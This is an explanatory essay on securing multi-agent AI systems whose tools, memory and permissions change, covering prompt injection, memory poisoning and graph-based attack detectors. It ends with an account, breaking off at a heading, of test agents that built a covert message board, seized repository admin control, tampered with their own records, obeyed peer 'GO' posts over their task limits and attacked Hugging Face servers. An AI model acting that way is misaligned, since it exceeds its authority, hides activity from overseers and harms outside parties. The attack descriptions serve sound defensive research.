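# Security of agent systems whose messages, tools, memory and permissions change while they run

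## Fixed and changing agent systems

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads input, chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and chooses again. A tool is a function or service the agent can call, such as an email account, a database or a shell, which runs typed commands. Most agents also have a memory, where they store information to read later, including notes, logs and often the files that hold their own instructions. Agents act under permissions, which are stored rules that let them take a class of actions. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, says an agent system has at least one generative model and software that equips it with tools.

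An agent system is two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared storage or delegated work. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, uses much the same definition. Its criterion is interaction, so ten agents running on one model can still count as ten.

Before a system goes live, its operator can check it, and a common starting point is a declared graph. This is the operator's written map of the agents (nodes) and the permitted message routes between them (edges). With the map, a list of tools and a list of permissions, the operator can work out what each agent could do and to whom. But the system may change after the check. Agents wake on timers, gain tools and permissions, and rewrite their notes, and some, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes, create subagents, which are further agents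 that do part of their work. A dynamic agent system is one whose members, channels, tools, memory or permissions change during operation. A channel here is any route by which one agent's output can reach another, whether or not the operator declared it.

### A team of five agents

Suppose an online shop runs its customer service with five agents. The intake agent reads customers' emails, and the records agent looks up orders. The refunds agent can issue refunds through the shop's payment service, and the reply agent writes and sends answers. A supervisor agent assigns work and approves refunds. The declared graph is a star, in which the supervisor exchanges messages with each of the other four agents and those four exchange none among themselves.

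The operator wants to be sure that nothing a customer writes can reach the refunds agent without passing through the supervisor. This is easy to verify on the first day, because customers' text enters at the intake agent, the intake agent can write only to the supervisor, and no tool connects the intake agent to the refunds agent.

The route matters because of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it for interview, which the system does. The flaw is hard to remove because a language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, with no built-in boundary between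 the operator's instructions and the candidate's data. David C doubts that developers will ever remove it fully. With an agent, the damage goes beyond a wrong score. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

In the shop, a complaint might contain a hidden instruction to issue a refund that no one owes. The supervisor could still follow that instruction in a star-shaped graph, but the graph confines the danger to one place, where the operator can put the strictest controls.

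### Four changes to the same team

The shop's agents work asynchronously, meaning that sender and receiver handle a message at different times, with no shared turn order. At 9 a.m. the supervisor learns that a parcel is lost and approves a $40 refund. At noon the parcel turns up. At 5 p.m. the refunds agent runs on its timer, finds the approval and pays. Nothing in the first-day check rules out the payment, because the message came from the right sender over a declared route. The check established who may write to whom, but not how long an approval stays valid or whether the agent that sent it would still be in service when the message was read.

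A time-of-check to time-of-use gap is the interval between a check and the use that relies on it, during which something can change. In a classic example, an attacker swaps a file after a program inspects it but before the program opens it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) applied the idea to agents in *Mind the Gap*. They took 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo, which tests agents on simulated office, banking and travel accounts, and judged by hand whether an early step reads something that a later step assumes is unchanged. They found this pattern in 56 tasks, which means only that the state could change between the two steps.

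Their remedies had mixed success. An automatic detector that worked from tool descriptions caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Fusing two tool calls into one cut the gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Combined with rewriting the user's request, these measures lowered the share of executed runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, cites later work that found the same race in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click. Fusing tool calls would do little for the shop, where eight hours and two agents separate the check from the use. The refunds agent would have to look up the parcel again just before paying.

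Now suppose the operator adds a task board as a tool that the intake agent and the refunds agent share. An outside server provides the board through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools. The intake agent posts a summary of each complaint, and the refunds agent reads the board for open cases. A customer's words now reach the refunds agent without passing through a supervisor. The declared graph has not changed, and every message along its edges still obeys the rules. But the operator's conclusion about routes no longer holds, because it was based on a tool list that did not include the board.

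A note saved in memory can cause harm weeks later. Suppose a customer says in an email that she is a reseller whose agreement entitles her to refunds without photographs of the damage, and the supervisor saves this as a note on her account. When she asks for a $300 refund three weeks later, the supervisor reads the note and treats it as shop policy. On the first day, the memory held only what the operator had put there, so it was reasonable to trust all of it. The operator can no longer assume this because the memory now includes a customer's claim, and the note may not record its source.

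*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, separates the permission to store a piece of information from its "activation authority", the right of that information to influence a later decision. The note was accurate and harmless as a record of what the customer wrote, but it became unsafe when the supervisor used it as a rule. A filter that looks only for malicious text when the note is stored could therefore be correct to pass it. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) recommends treating every memory store as a trust boundary, with checks on what comes out as well as on what goes in.

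In the last change, the operator gives the reply agent permission to issue $20 vouchers, to spare customers a wait. The supervisor has always passed customers' words to the reply agent, which needs them to write an answer. That was a small risk while the agent could only send mail, and the operator judged the route safe on that basis. The route has not changed, but the judgment is out of date because the agent can now issue vouchers.

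Permission changes caused security problems before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a commercial time-sharing computer. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. According to Hardy, the code that wrote the output had been correct and "became wrong" when the staff added the permission.

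A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. An agent's authority is broader than its permissions, because it includes everything the agent can bring about at a given moment through its permissions, its credentials and the agents it can direct. In Hardy's example, a user who had no permission to touch the billing file destroyed it by having the compiler write debugging output there. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would then write debugging output only with a token from the user, who had none for the billing file.

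Language models make the remedy harder to apply, because the deputy cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is following. David C calls them "inherently confusable" for this reason and advises designers to limit what a confused model could do. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the standard principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. David C also relays a stricter version, in which a model that processes text from some party drops to that party's privileges. The reply agent could then issue no vouchers while a customer's email was in its context.

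Least privilege must be maintained as an agent runs. The smallest sufficient set of permissions depends on the agent's job, which may change within hours and leave the agent with permissions it no longer needs. These stay in force until revocation, the withdrawal of authority granted earlier. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who answered NIST's request widely agreed that established security principles remain relevant to agents but need adapting.

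### Does a verified property survive?

The four changes fit one notation. Write the state of the system at time t as

S(t) = (A(t), C(t), T(t), M(t), P(t)),

where A is the set of agents, C the channels together with any messages waiting in them, T the tools, M the memory and P the permissions. The task board altered T and, through it, C. The reseller's note altered M, and the vouchers altered P. A changes whenever an agent starts a subagent. The lost parcel sits outside the tuple, in the world on which the agents act, and so a late message can cause a wrong payment even if all five components stay put.

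Published models divide the state a little differently. Chen and colleagues divide it into model parameters, memory, tools, and workflow (including routing), and track the outside world separately. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides it into active connections, each agent's knowledge, and permissions, and treats every MCP operation as a single step from one state to the next.

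Let φ be the property that the operator verified, for instance that no customer's text reaches the refunds agent except through the supervisor. The operator knows that φ held for S(t0) and needs to know whether it still holds for S(t1). The operator can show that every change the system allows preserves φ, so that by induction φ survives any number of such changes, or can check φ again at t1, close enough to the moment of use that nothing can change in between. Saltzer and Schroeder warn against relying on the earlier check alone. In a passage that the security blog Shostack + Friends (2005) reprints, they advise scepticism towards any design that saves time by remembering the result of an authority check, and require the system to update remembered results whenever authority changes.

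*On Protection in Operating Systems*, by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, showed in the 1970s that the inductive route has limits. The paper models a system's state as subjects (such as running programs), objects (such as files), and a matrix that records which rights each subject has over each object. Commands add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects, in no order fixed beforehand. The paper calls a situation safe if an unreliable subject cannot pass a right to someone who did not already have it. It proves that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind.

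The theorem doesn't rule out a proof for one particular system or for a restricted class of systems. The same paper gives an algorithm for one such class, though it acknowledges that the class is not very realistic. The theorem also assumes no limit on how many subjects and objects the commands can create, so an operator who caps the number of agents and tools has an easier problem, at least for permissions. However, the matrix contains nothing like the reseller's note, because it records who may read a file but not what a language model might do after reading it.

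### A map that changed and a map that was never complete

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that when agents from several organisations form temporary teams, the make-up of the system is "no longer fixed or fully known in advance". A graph of the system declared in advance could therefore become outdated or be incomplete from the start, and an operator could face either problem without the other.

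The declared graph listed every channel on the first day but missed the one the task board later created. Suppose instead that the shop's order records had always had a comment field, which the intake agent could fill in and the refunds agent could read, and that the declared graph left it out. The graph would then have been incomplete from the start, and the operator's proof of φ would have been wrong on the day it was made. In the notation above, the task board is a difference between C(t0) and C(t1), while the comment field is a difference between C(t0) and the declared graph. An operator can tell which has happened by restoring the system to its first-day state and checking whether the failure is still possible.

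The remedies also differ. Rechecking φ after every change would catch the task board but not the comment field, because the map would be the same and so would the result of the check. To deal with the comment field, the operator has to look for undeclared channels or put a control at the payment service itself. One such control is a policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model that permits or refuses each action by written rules. It can require approval however the request arrived.

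Yang and colleagues make both points about defences in general. Changes in membership, routing, delegation or shared state can invalidate a defence's assumptions while the system runs, and a defence cannot reliably detect a failure outside what it observes. There is little evidence on the first point. Of the 44 evaluation and benchmark works they audited, 42 keep the system's membership fixed, and the other two allow only limited spawning of new agents under a single administrator. Most published results therefore describe systems in which A never changes, and they provide little evidence about what happens when it does.

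The results are also hard to compare. Thirteen of the 44 works compute an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal, but they define attempts and success differently, so a 60% rate in one benchmark may not measure the same event as a 60% rate in another. This matters for graph-based detectors, which look for a compromised agent in the pattern of messages along the declared routes. A detector that scores well on a fixed team with a complete map of those routes has not been tested on the task board or the comment field.

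## Defences built on a declared message graph

An attacker who controls one agent in a team can mislead the others only by sending messages along the graph. Software with access to each message, its sender and its recipient can look for the source of the misleading messages and cut it off. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence based on this idea, and later researchers have extended it or compared their own detectors with it.

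### How G-Safeguard works

G-Safeguard runs at the end of each round of conversation. A round is one pass through the team, in which each agent reads what its neighbours wrote and then replies. The software first builds an utterance graph, whose nodes are the agents and whose edges are the routes that messages took. A text-embedding model converts text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. If R_i(t) is what agent i wrote in round t, and T is the embedding model, the node for agent i holds

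h_i = T(R_i(1), …, R_i(t)).

The edge from agent i to agent j holds a summary of everything that i has sent to j:

e_ij = F(T(m_ij(1)), …, T(m_ij(K))).

Here m_ij(k) is the k-th message from i to j, and F is a learned function whose output does not depend on the order of the messages. K can be smaller than the number of rounds, because i may not send j a message in every round.

A graph neural network then scores the agents. This is a neural network that repeatedly updates the numbers at each node from the numbers at neighbouring nodes. Each layer computes

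h_i ← COMB(h_i, AGGR{ψ(h_j, e_ji) : j sends to i}).

The function ψ combines a sender's numbers with those of its messages, AGGR pools the results over all senders, and COMB merges the pool with the agent's own numbers. After L layers, the numbers at a node depend on agents up to L steps away, so the score for an agent's answer takes account of what other agents told it. A filter that inspects one message at a time has no such information. The last step produces a probability that the agent is under attack,

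p_i = σ(f(h_i)),

where f is a learned scoring function and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues trained the network on conversations in which they knew who the attackers were. The training penalty for each agent was

−[y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)],

with y_i = 1 for an attacker and 0 for any other agent, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Finally, G-Safeguard removes the outgoing edges of every flagged agent from the next round's graph:

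E(t+1) ← E(t+1) \ {(i, j) : i is flagged in round t}.

The software lets a flagged agent read messages but doesn't deliver the ones it writes. In the online shop, this would stop a compromised intake agent from passing a customer's hidden instruction to the supervisor, but it would also hold up every other complaint. If the software flagged the supervisor, all work would stop. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot prevent the first compromise. By the time the software identifies an attacker, other agents may already treat what it wrote as true.

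### Attacks and results

Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. In the prompt attack, some agents had instructions to argue for wrong answers to questions from CSQA (common sense), MMLU (academic subjects) or GSM8K (school mathematics). In the tool attack, the attacking agents picked out an instruction hidden in a tool's output and passed it to the others. In the memory attack, the attacking agents had false passages in their context and tried to convince the other agents of conclusions drawn from them. The researchers arranged the agents in chains, trees, stars and random graphs, and repeated the tests with five language models.

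The attack success rate here is the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer wrongly. It starts above zero because agents make mistakes even without an attack. With GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain, 29% of answers on CSQA were wrong before the agents exchanged any messages. After three rounds, the rate was 46% without the defence and 27.5% with it. In this case, G-Safeguard stopped practically all of the spread, leaving about as many errors as the agents had made on their own.

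The table gives the attack success rate after three rounds, in percent, first without and then with G-Safeguard.

| Topology | Prompt attack on CSQA, DeepSeek-V3 | Tool attack, GPT-4o-mini | Tool attack, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Memory attack, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 55 → 31 | 37 → 3 | 21 → 29 | 41 → 15 |
| Tree | 63 → 29 | 48 → 4 | 26 → 29 | 43 → 14 |
| Star | 74 → 29 | 40 → 4 | 17 → 25 | 51 → 20 |
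| Random | 76 → 32 | 26 → 3 | 18 → 24 | 45 → 17 |

Most of the reductions are large, but the tool attack on Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded more often with the defence than without it in all four topologies. The tool attack on DeepSeek-V3 also succeeded more often in the tree topology, rising from 47% to 51%. The researchers trained the detector only on conversations among GPT-4o-mini agents, and the defence worked best against tool attacks on that model. What the detector learned about tool attacks may therefore not transfer well to other models, although what it learned about prompt and memory attacks did. On GSM8K the attacks spread so little that the defence had little to prevent.

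### Later detectors

G-Safeguard needs labelled examples of attacks, which an operator may not have for a new attack. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) describes how BlindGuard (August 2025) avoids this need by learning from normal runs and artificially corrupted versions of them. XG-Guard (December 2025) also works without attack labels and looks for anomalies at two levels. All three detectors identify suspicious agents after they have sent messages, and the usual response is to isolate those agents.

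In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) changed the detector to distinguish attackers from infected agents, which began with correct answers and came to repeat the attacker's claims. When they dealt only with the attackers in a preliminary experiment, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11% higher in the memory attack and 30% higher in the tool attack than when they dealt with both groups. Their detector has separate outputs for the two classes and uses the change in an agent's text from one round to the next as a sign of infection. It also uses the graph, because an agent is unlikely to be infected if it has no suspicious neighbour.

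INFA-Guard keeps every edge and replaces a presumed attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least suspicious. It also has a language model clean up the replies of infected agents. On random graphs with GPT-4o-mini, the tool attack succeeded 67.5% of the time without a defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. Replacement suits a team of agents that debate a question in equal roles. It would suit the shop less well because the copy has the same role, memory and tools as the healthy agent, so a copy of the reply agent could not issue refunds.

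Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, moved the check to before delivery. Their software adds an incoming message to the recipient's node and runs a graph neural network as a cheap stand-in for several rounds of conversation. A second network, trained only on clean runs, tries to reconstruct the predicted state of each agent and of the whole team. A large reconstruction error means that the message would push the team into a state unlike those in the clean runs. The threshold is

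τ = median + k × 1.4826 × MAD,

where MAD is the median absolute deviation of the errors in clean runs and k is 3. If an error exceeds τ, SAIGuard blocks a message from outside, or asks the sender to write it again if someone tampered with it on the way.

Shi and colleagues compared the detectors on eight agents with three attack instances, averaging over four topologies and four attack types. The attack success rate was 34.6% without a defence, 20.3% with BlindGuard, 17.4% with G-Safeguard, 16.5% with XG-Guard and 5.4% with SAIGuard. Most of SAIGuard's advantage came from memory poisoning, where the attack success rate was 3.4% with SAIGuard and 39.0% with the best of the other detectors. The agents also got more tasks right with SAIGuard (89.8%) than with XG-Guard (80.1%), which fits the argument that isolating agents harms their work. Checking messages before delivery would matter even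 more in the shop, where a refund may already have been paid by the end of the round.

### Choosing which channels to watch

Checking every message costs money and time, and some harmless messages get blocked by mistake. Li and colleagues therefore try to predict which channels would do the most damage if false information passed along them, so that an operator can put a detector there. Their method, MESA, gives each channel e the score

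MESA(e) = (1/|F|) Σ r_f(e),

where F is a set of eight features and r_f(e) is the channel's rank on feature f, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and turned so that a higher value means more risk. Six features come from the graph alone. They include the share of shortest paths that use the channel, whether any other route connects its two ends, and how many other connections the sender and receiver have. More connections lower the score, because a well-connected agent can compare sources. The other two features come from ordinary runs without an attack. The researchers remove the channel, or replace its messages with empty filler, and measure how much the team's accuracy falls.

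To test the ranking, Li and colleagues corrupted one channel at a time, using a language model to replace the content of that channel's messages with plausible but false content. An attack succeeded if the agents then failed a task they had previously got right. The tests covered eight topologies (hub, chain, hierarchy, ring, mesh, a hybrid and two random graphs) and tasks in customer service, software engineering and debate.

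In Li and colleagues' customer service tests, the average attack success rate was about 35% in the chain and 10% in the mesh, where every agent talks to every other. Wang and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. With four of their five models, the prompt attack on CSQA misled more agents in random graphs than in chains. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues put attackers at the nodes, where an attacker with more connections reaches more agents, whereas Li and colleagues corrupted a single edge. In a dense graph, the agent receiving that corrupted message also hears from many others. A dense graph may therefore protect against one tampered message while exposing the team to a compromised member, so neither result shows which topology is safest in general.

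Attack success also depended on the kind of work. In debate, attacks succeeded only about 7% of the time, since all the agents could see the question and correct one another. In customer service, each agent knew only its own part of the case, and the most consequential 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks.

MESA found many of those channels without any data on attacks. In customer service, on five of the named topologies, the top 10% of its ranking covered 33.9% of successful attacks. Random choice covered 15.5%, the graph features alone 16.9%, and a perfect ranking made with hindsight 39.6%. Most of the gain came from observing the agents as they ran, rather than from the shape of the graph. In software engineering, where every agent had the full specification, MESA beat random choice by only 1.2 percentage points.

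Covering an attack does not stop it, so Li and colleagues added a detector that checks whether the receiver's other evidence supports the claims in a message. The detector prevented 32.2% of attacks when placed on the 20% of channels that MESA ranked highest, compared with 14.0% when they chose channels at random. Watching every channel prevented 34.0% and took more than four times as many detector calls. Accuracy on tasks without an attack was 93.3% with MESA's placement, 97.4% with random placement and 90.9% with full monitoring. These figures come from 20 customer-service cases and ten combinations of model and topology, and the 95% confidence intervals for attacks prevented overlap (21 to 44% for MESA, 0 to 29% for random placement). The detector let about two thirds of the attacks through even when it watched every channel, so a better ranking alone cannot remove this limit.

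The placement of defences can become a weakness if the attacker learns it. Li and colleagues let the defender protect two channels and the attacker corrupt three. An attacker who knew the ranking but not the protected set attacked the top channels, including the protected ones, and succeeded between 7% and 20% of the time. An attacker who also knew which channels were protected attacked the next three in the ranking and succeeded up to 97% of the time. Across the chain, ring and hub, this knowledge raised the average success rate from 9.2% to 58.3%. Choosing the two protected channels at random from the top four before each run lowered the informed attacker's rate to 47.8%.

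Li and colleagues say MESA's central condition is that channels keep their identity across runs long enough for the operator to estimate their risk and act on it. A workflow may branch or loop, as long as the same channels recur. For short-lived agents and routes, they suggest scoring reusable route templates or updating the scores during operation, but leave both to future work. They also advise refreshing the ranking whenever a component changes. For example, if the shop's reply agent gains the power to issue vouchers, the channel from the supervisor to that agent becomes more dangerous, but its score stays the same until someone repeats the measurements.

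### Assumptions that a change can break

Yang and colleagues list stable topology, synchrony and complete logs among the conditions a defence may depend on. Five assumptions matter most for the graph-based defences, and the changes in the shop break them in different ways.

The first assumption is that the defender knows which agents exist, because a detector can score only agents that have a node in the graph. Suppose the intake agent starts a subagent to translate foreign complaints. If the software that runs the team records the new agent, G-Safeguard can add a node and score it like the others. Without that record, the translations appear under the intake agent's name, and the detector may flag the wrong agent or none. New agents also change the proportion of attackers, which experimenters usually set in advance. Yang and colleagues note that if agents can start others, a claim of robustness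 against a given fraction of malicious agents is incomplete unless the system defines which agents count as members and how much trust a new agent inherits.

Graph-based defences also assume that the graph includes every channel agents use to communicate. The shop's task board breaks this assumption, because the detector would receive no edge for the text the intake agent posts there. Even if the detector flagged the intake agent for some other reason, cutting the agent's edge to the supervisor would not stop it from posting on the board. Any other undeclared channel, such as a shared file in which two agents leave each other notes, creates the same problem.

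A third assumption is that agents act in shared rounds, which agents that wake on timers don't do. G-Safeguard makes its decision when a round ends, and in each round an agent acts only after the agents that send to it have finished. In the shop, an approval the supervisor sends at 9 a.m. waits until the refunds agent wakes at 5 p.m. If G-Safeguard flags the supervisor at noon, it removes the edge for future messages, but the approval is already in the queue. An operator could impose artificial rounds, say one an hour, but would then have to decide how to handle messages that cross from one to the next. Removing the sender's unread messages along with its edges would solve the problem in this case.

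These defences also need agents to keep stable identities. G-Safeguard scores an agent on everything it has written so far, and INFA-Guard tracks how its text changes between rounds. If the operator restarts the refunds agent under a new name, this history is lost. If the name stays but the model behind it changes, the history describes the old model, and a harmless change of style could look like an infection. MESA has a similar problem with channels because each of its scores applies to a particular pair of agents.

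The last assumption is that tools and memory do not change. G-Safeguard computes the numbers at each node only from what the agent writes, so the reply agent could gain the voucher tool without any change in its score. SAIGuard handles this better because its description of each agent includes memory and tool access. But its baseline for normal behaviour comes from clean runs with the old tools, so a harmless new tool could trigger alarms until the operator collects new runs and recalibrates the threshold.

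An attack can still spread through memory after a defence isolates the agent it came through. If the supervisor has already saved the reseller's claim as a note, isolating the intake agent does not remove the note, and a subagent that inherits the supervisor's memory receives the claim without any message that a detector could inspect. A change in permissions may not appear in the conversation at all.

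### Tests on larger and changing graphs

Some of these assumptions are less strict than they appear. The functions in G-Safeguard's network apply to one node and its neighbours at a time, so they do not depend on the number of agents. Wang and colleagues trained the detector on teams of eight and used it without retraining on teams of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. After three rounds, the attack success rate in the team of 20 was 25.9% without the defence and zero with it. The defence reduced the rate from 50.8% to 11.5% in the team of 65, the hardest case, and from 22.8% to 2.2% in the team of 80. The detector also worked on random graphs, as the table above shows.

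This is good evidence that G-Safeguard can work on graphs other than the one it was trained on, but it does need an accurate record of the current graph. The detector could therefore keep working in a system that changes a good deal, provided the system logs every new agent and route, but a single unlogged route could defeat it even if nothing else changes. Wang and colleagues conclude from the transfer results that the method should also work where the topology changes constantly, but they did not test this. A detector that works on many different graphs may still fail when the graph changes partway through a conversation.

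Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, did run an experiment with changing graphs. Their method needs no training. It gives each agent a separate node for every round, so that all edges point forward in time, and asks a language model outside the team to label each edge. The label g is 1 if the receiver agreed with the sender, −1 if it disagreed and 0 if the message made little difference. In the last round, an agent scores 1 if its answer matches the team's final answer and −1 otherwise. Earlier scores follow by working backwards:

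S_i(t) = (1/k) Σ_j g_ij S_j(t+1),

where the sum runs over the k agents that received a message from agent i. Suppose three agents receive its message, two disagree, one ignores it, and all three end up with the team's answer. The sender's score for that round is then (−1 − 1 + 0)/3, or about −0.67. The method averages each agent's scores over the rounds and flags any agent whose average differs from the others' by at least 1.5 on average. It then removes the messages that agent sent.

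For the dynamic test, Wu and colleagues gradually changed the graph during testing and also varied the type of attack and the agents under attack. They used a flat team and a hierarchy with separate advisers. Without a defence, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 81% on a fixed graph to 78% in the dynamic test for the flat team, and from 80% to 78% for the hierarchy. With the new method, it stayed at 88% for the flat team and fell from 86% to 85% for the hierarchy. With G-Safeguard, it fell from 85% to 83% for the flat team and from 83% to 81% for the hierarchy.

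All these averages include runs without any attack, and by this measure the four rival defences lose about 2 points each. In the runs with an attack, the average loss is close to the 3 points that Wu and colleagues report. The loss is small, and G-Safeguard still left the teams better off than no defence. Its ability to identify the attacker fell somewhat more, from 87% to 84% in the flat team and from 88% to 83% in the hierarchy.

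The experiment covers only part of what changes in a working system, since Wu and colleagues altered the message graph but mention no changes to tools, memory or permissions. They do not specify how they altered the graph, how often, or whether agents joined and left. They describe the changes as gradual over the testing period, so the graph probably changed between questions and stayed fixed while the agents answered each one. Their standard set-up runs three synchronous rounds per question, with a complete log of who wrote to whom.

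These conditions favour Wu and colleagues' method, which starts afresh with each question. It would be harder to use in the shop. The backward calculation cannot begin until there is a final answer, and a day of customer service produces many separate actions but no common answer to compare each agent against. By the time the calculation flagged the supervisor, the refunds agent might already have paid. The method also identifies attackers by their distance from the rest of the team, so it works only if most agents are uncompromised, and Wu and colleagues exclude attacks by larger groups from their claims. It is also sensitive to the detection threshold. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 1.7 cut the detection rate to 47%.

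Even limited tests of this kind are unusual. Yang and colleagues observe in their review that many evaluations keep the threat fixed during a run, while deployed systems may start new agents, reroute messages, and delegate or withdraw authority. They give no count to support this observation, but their audit figures on fixed membership are consistent with it. They also say that many studies fix the topology and roles. The published results are hard to apply to changing systems because papers often describe their test setups incompletely. Of the 44 evaluation works in the audit, 38 report the communication topology, but only 18 give the exact number of agents.

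The audit also shows that researchers seldom isolate the effect of the connections between agents. In 36 of the works, the research question has no meaningful single-agent version, so the natural test is to keep the team and vary the relation between its members, for instance by removing a channel. Twelve works do this. Yang and colleagues found even less work on recovery. A defence that cuts off an attacker leaves in place whatever the attacker has already put into memory and any authority that has passed to other agents. Researchers evaluate the repair of such damage less directly than prevention.

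## The message board built by agents at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The declared graph for such a test has a node for every agent and no edges. By the second day, some agents were exchanging messages through a service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents eventually did so, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

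Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's technical report and one outside investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They did the work for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, supplied the data and could remove confidential material from their text. Because many transcripts were very long, the researchers left most of the reading to AI agents running on one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers caught several errors in this analysis and expect others remain, so the counts below are estimates. Some of the agents under study had also tampered with records of their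 own actions, though the only cases the researchers found were small tests.

### A shared package repository

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from Artifactory, a repository program made by JFrog. All the agents used the same copy.

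As Wijk and colleagues understand it, Artifactory's makers did not design it to keep users' activity separate. An agent with only the permissions for installing packages could see traces of what other agents had fetched and create folders that they could read. It could leave a message for any agent that looked there by using the message as a folder's name.

Agents had used the repository in a similar way in May, according to OpenAI. During a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking others to upload it, and more notes followed. In late June agents gained administrator control of the repository, and in early July their traffic brought it down. OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, removed the login the agents had shared and blocked the route they had used to become administrators. The rebuild also erased the messages. Testing resumed the next day.

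OpenAI rebuilt the repository, which returned the system almost to its first state. Restoring that state is the way to tell whether a map of the system has become outdated or was incomplete from the start. A new message board appeared in the rebuilt repository on 8 July, so the channels had been there from the start, like the comment field in the shop's order records. The comparison was imperfect because OpenAI had changed some access rules, and because the model behind most of the later activity had trained while the first board was in use, which may have made its agents more likely to look for another one.

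### From 8 to 13 July

On the afternoon of 8 July, an agent discovered that it could create folders in the repository. It later concluded that its task was impossible, and at about 23:00 UTC it used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, the total was over 70,000 messages and files.

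On 9 July the agents learned to run commands on a computer that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left exposed, which gave them a convenient route to the internet. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose private files. Another agent repeated the attack and posted instructions, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. At about 16:00 an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server.

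Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Activity fell sharply after about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once for reasons the researchers could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

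Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. In a later analysis of about 17,600 recovered actions, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face described the attacker as a single agent trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Hugging Face's logs covered only its own systems, but much of the coordination had taken place inside OpenAI.

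### Division of labour

The agent that started the board had a limited budget. When a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, the first gave it a file of notes and findings. The second agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of the work they received. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that originated with this coordinator.

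During the attack, other coordinators assigned agents to specialised "lanes". As the main list of messages grew too long, some agents created mailboxes, each a folder for messages to one agent. Agents marked a post HOLD to ask others to wait, and VETO to object to a plan. These conventions worked unevenly. One agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset and dropped the idea after another vetoed it. Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead.

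On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents posted public keys, which let readers check that a signature came from the key's holder, and together they sent 429 signed messages. Readers could use the signatures to tell that two messages had the same author, but not whether that author was entitled to the name. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

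OpenAI had never given the coordinators permission to direct other agents, but they could direct hundreds because those agents were willing to follow posts on the board. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because the task did not authorise it. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation. Credentials also spread through the board, since any agent that read a posted credential could use it. A list of each agent's original permissions would not have shown the coordinators' authority or the access that agents gained from posted credentials.

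### Counting the channels

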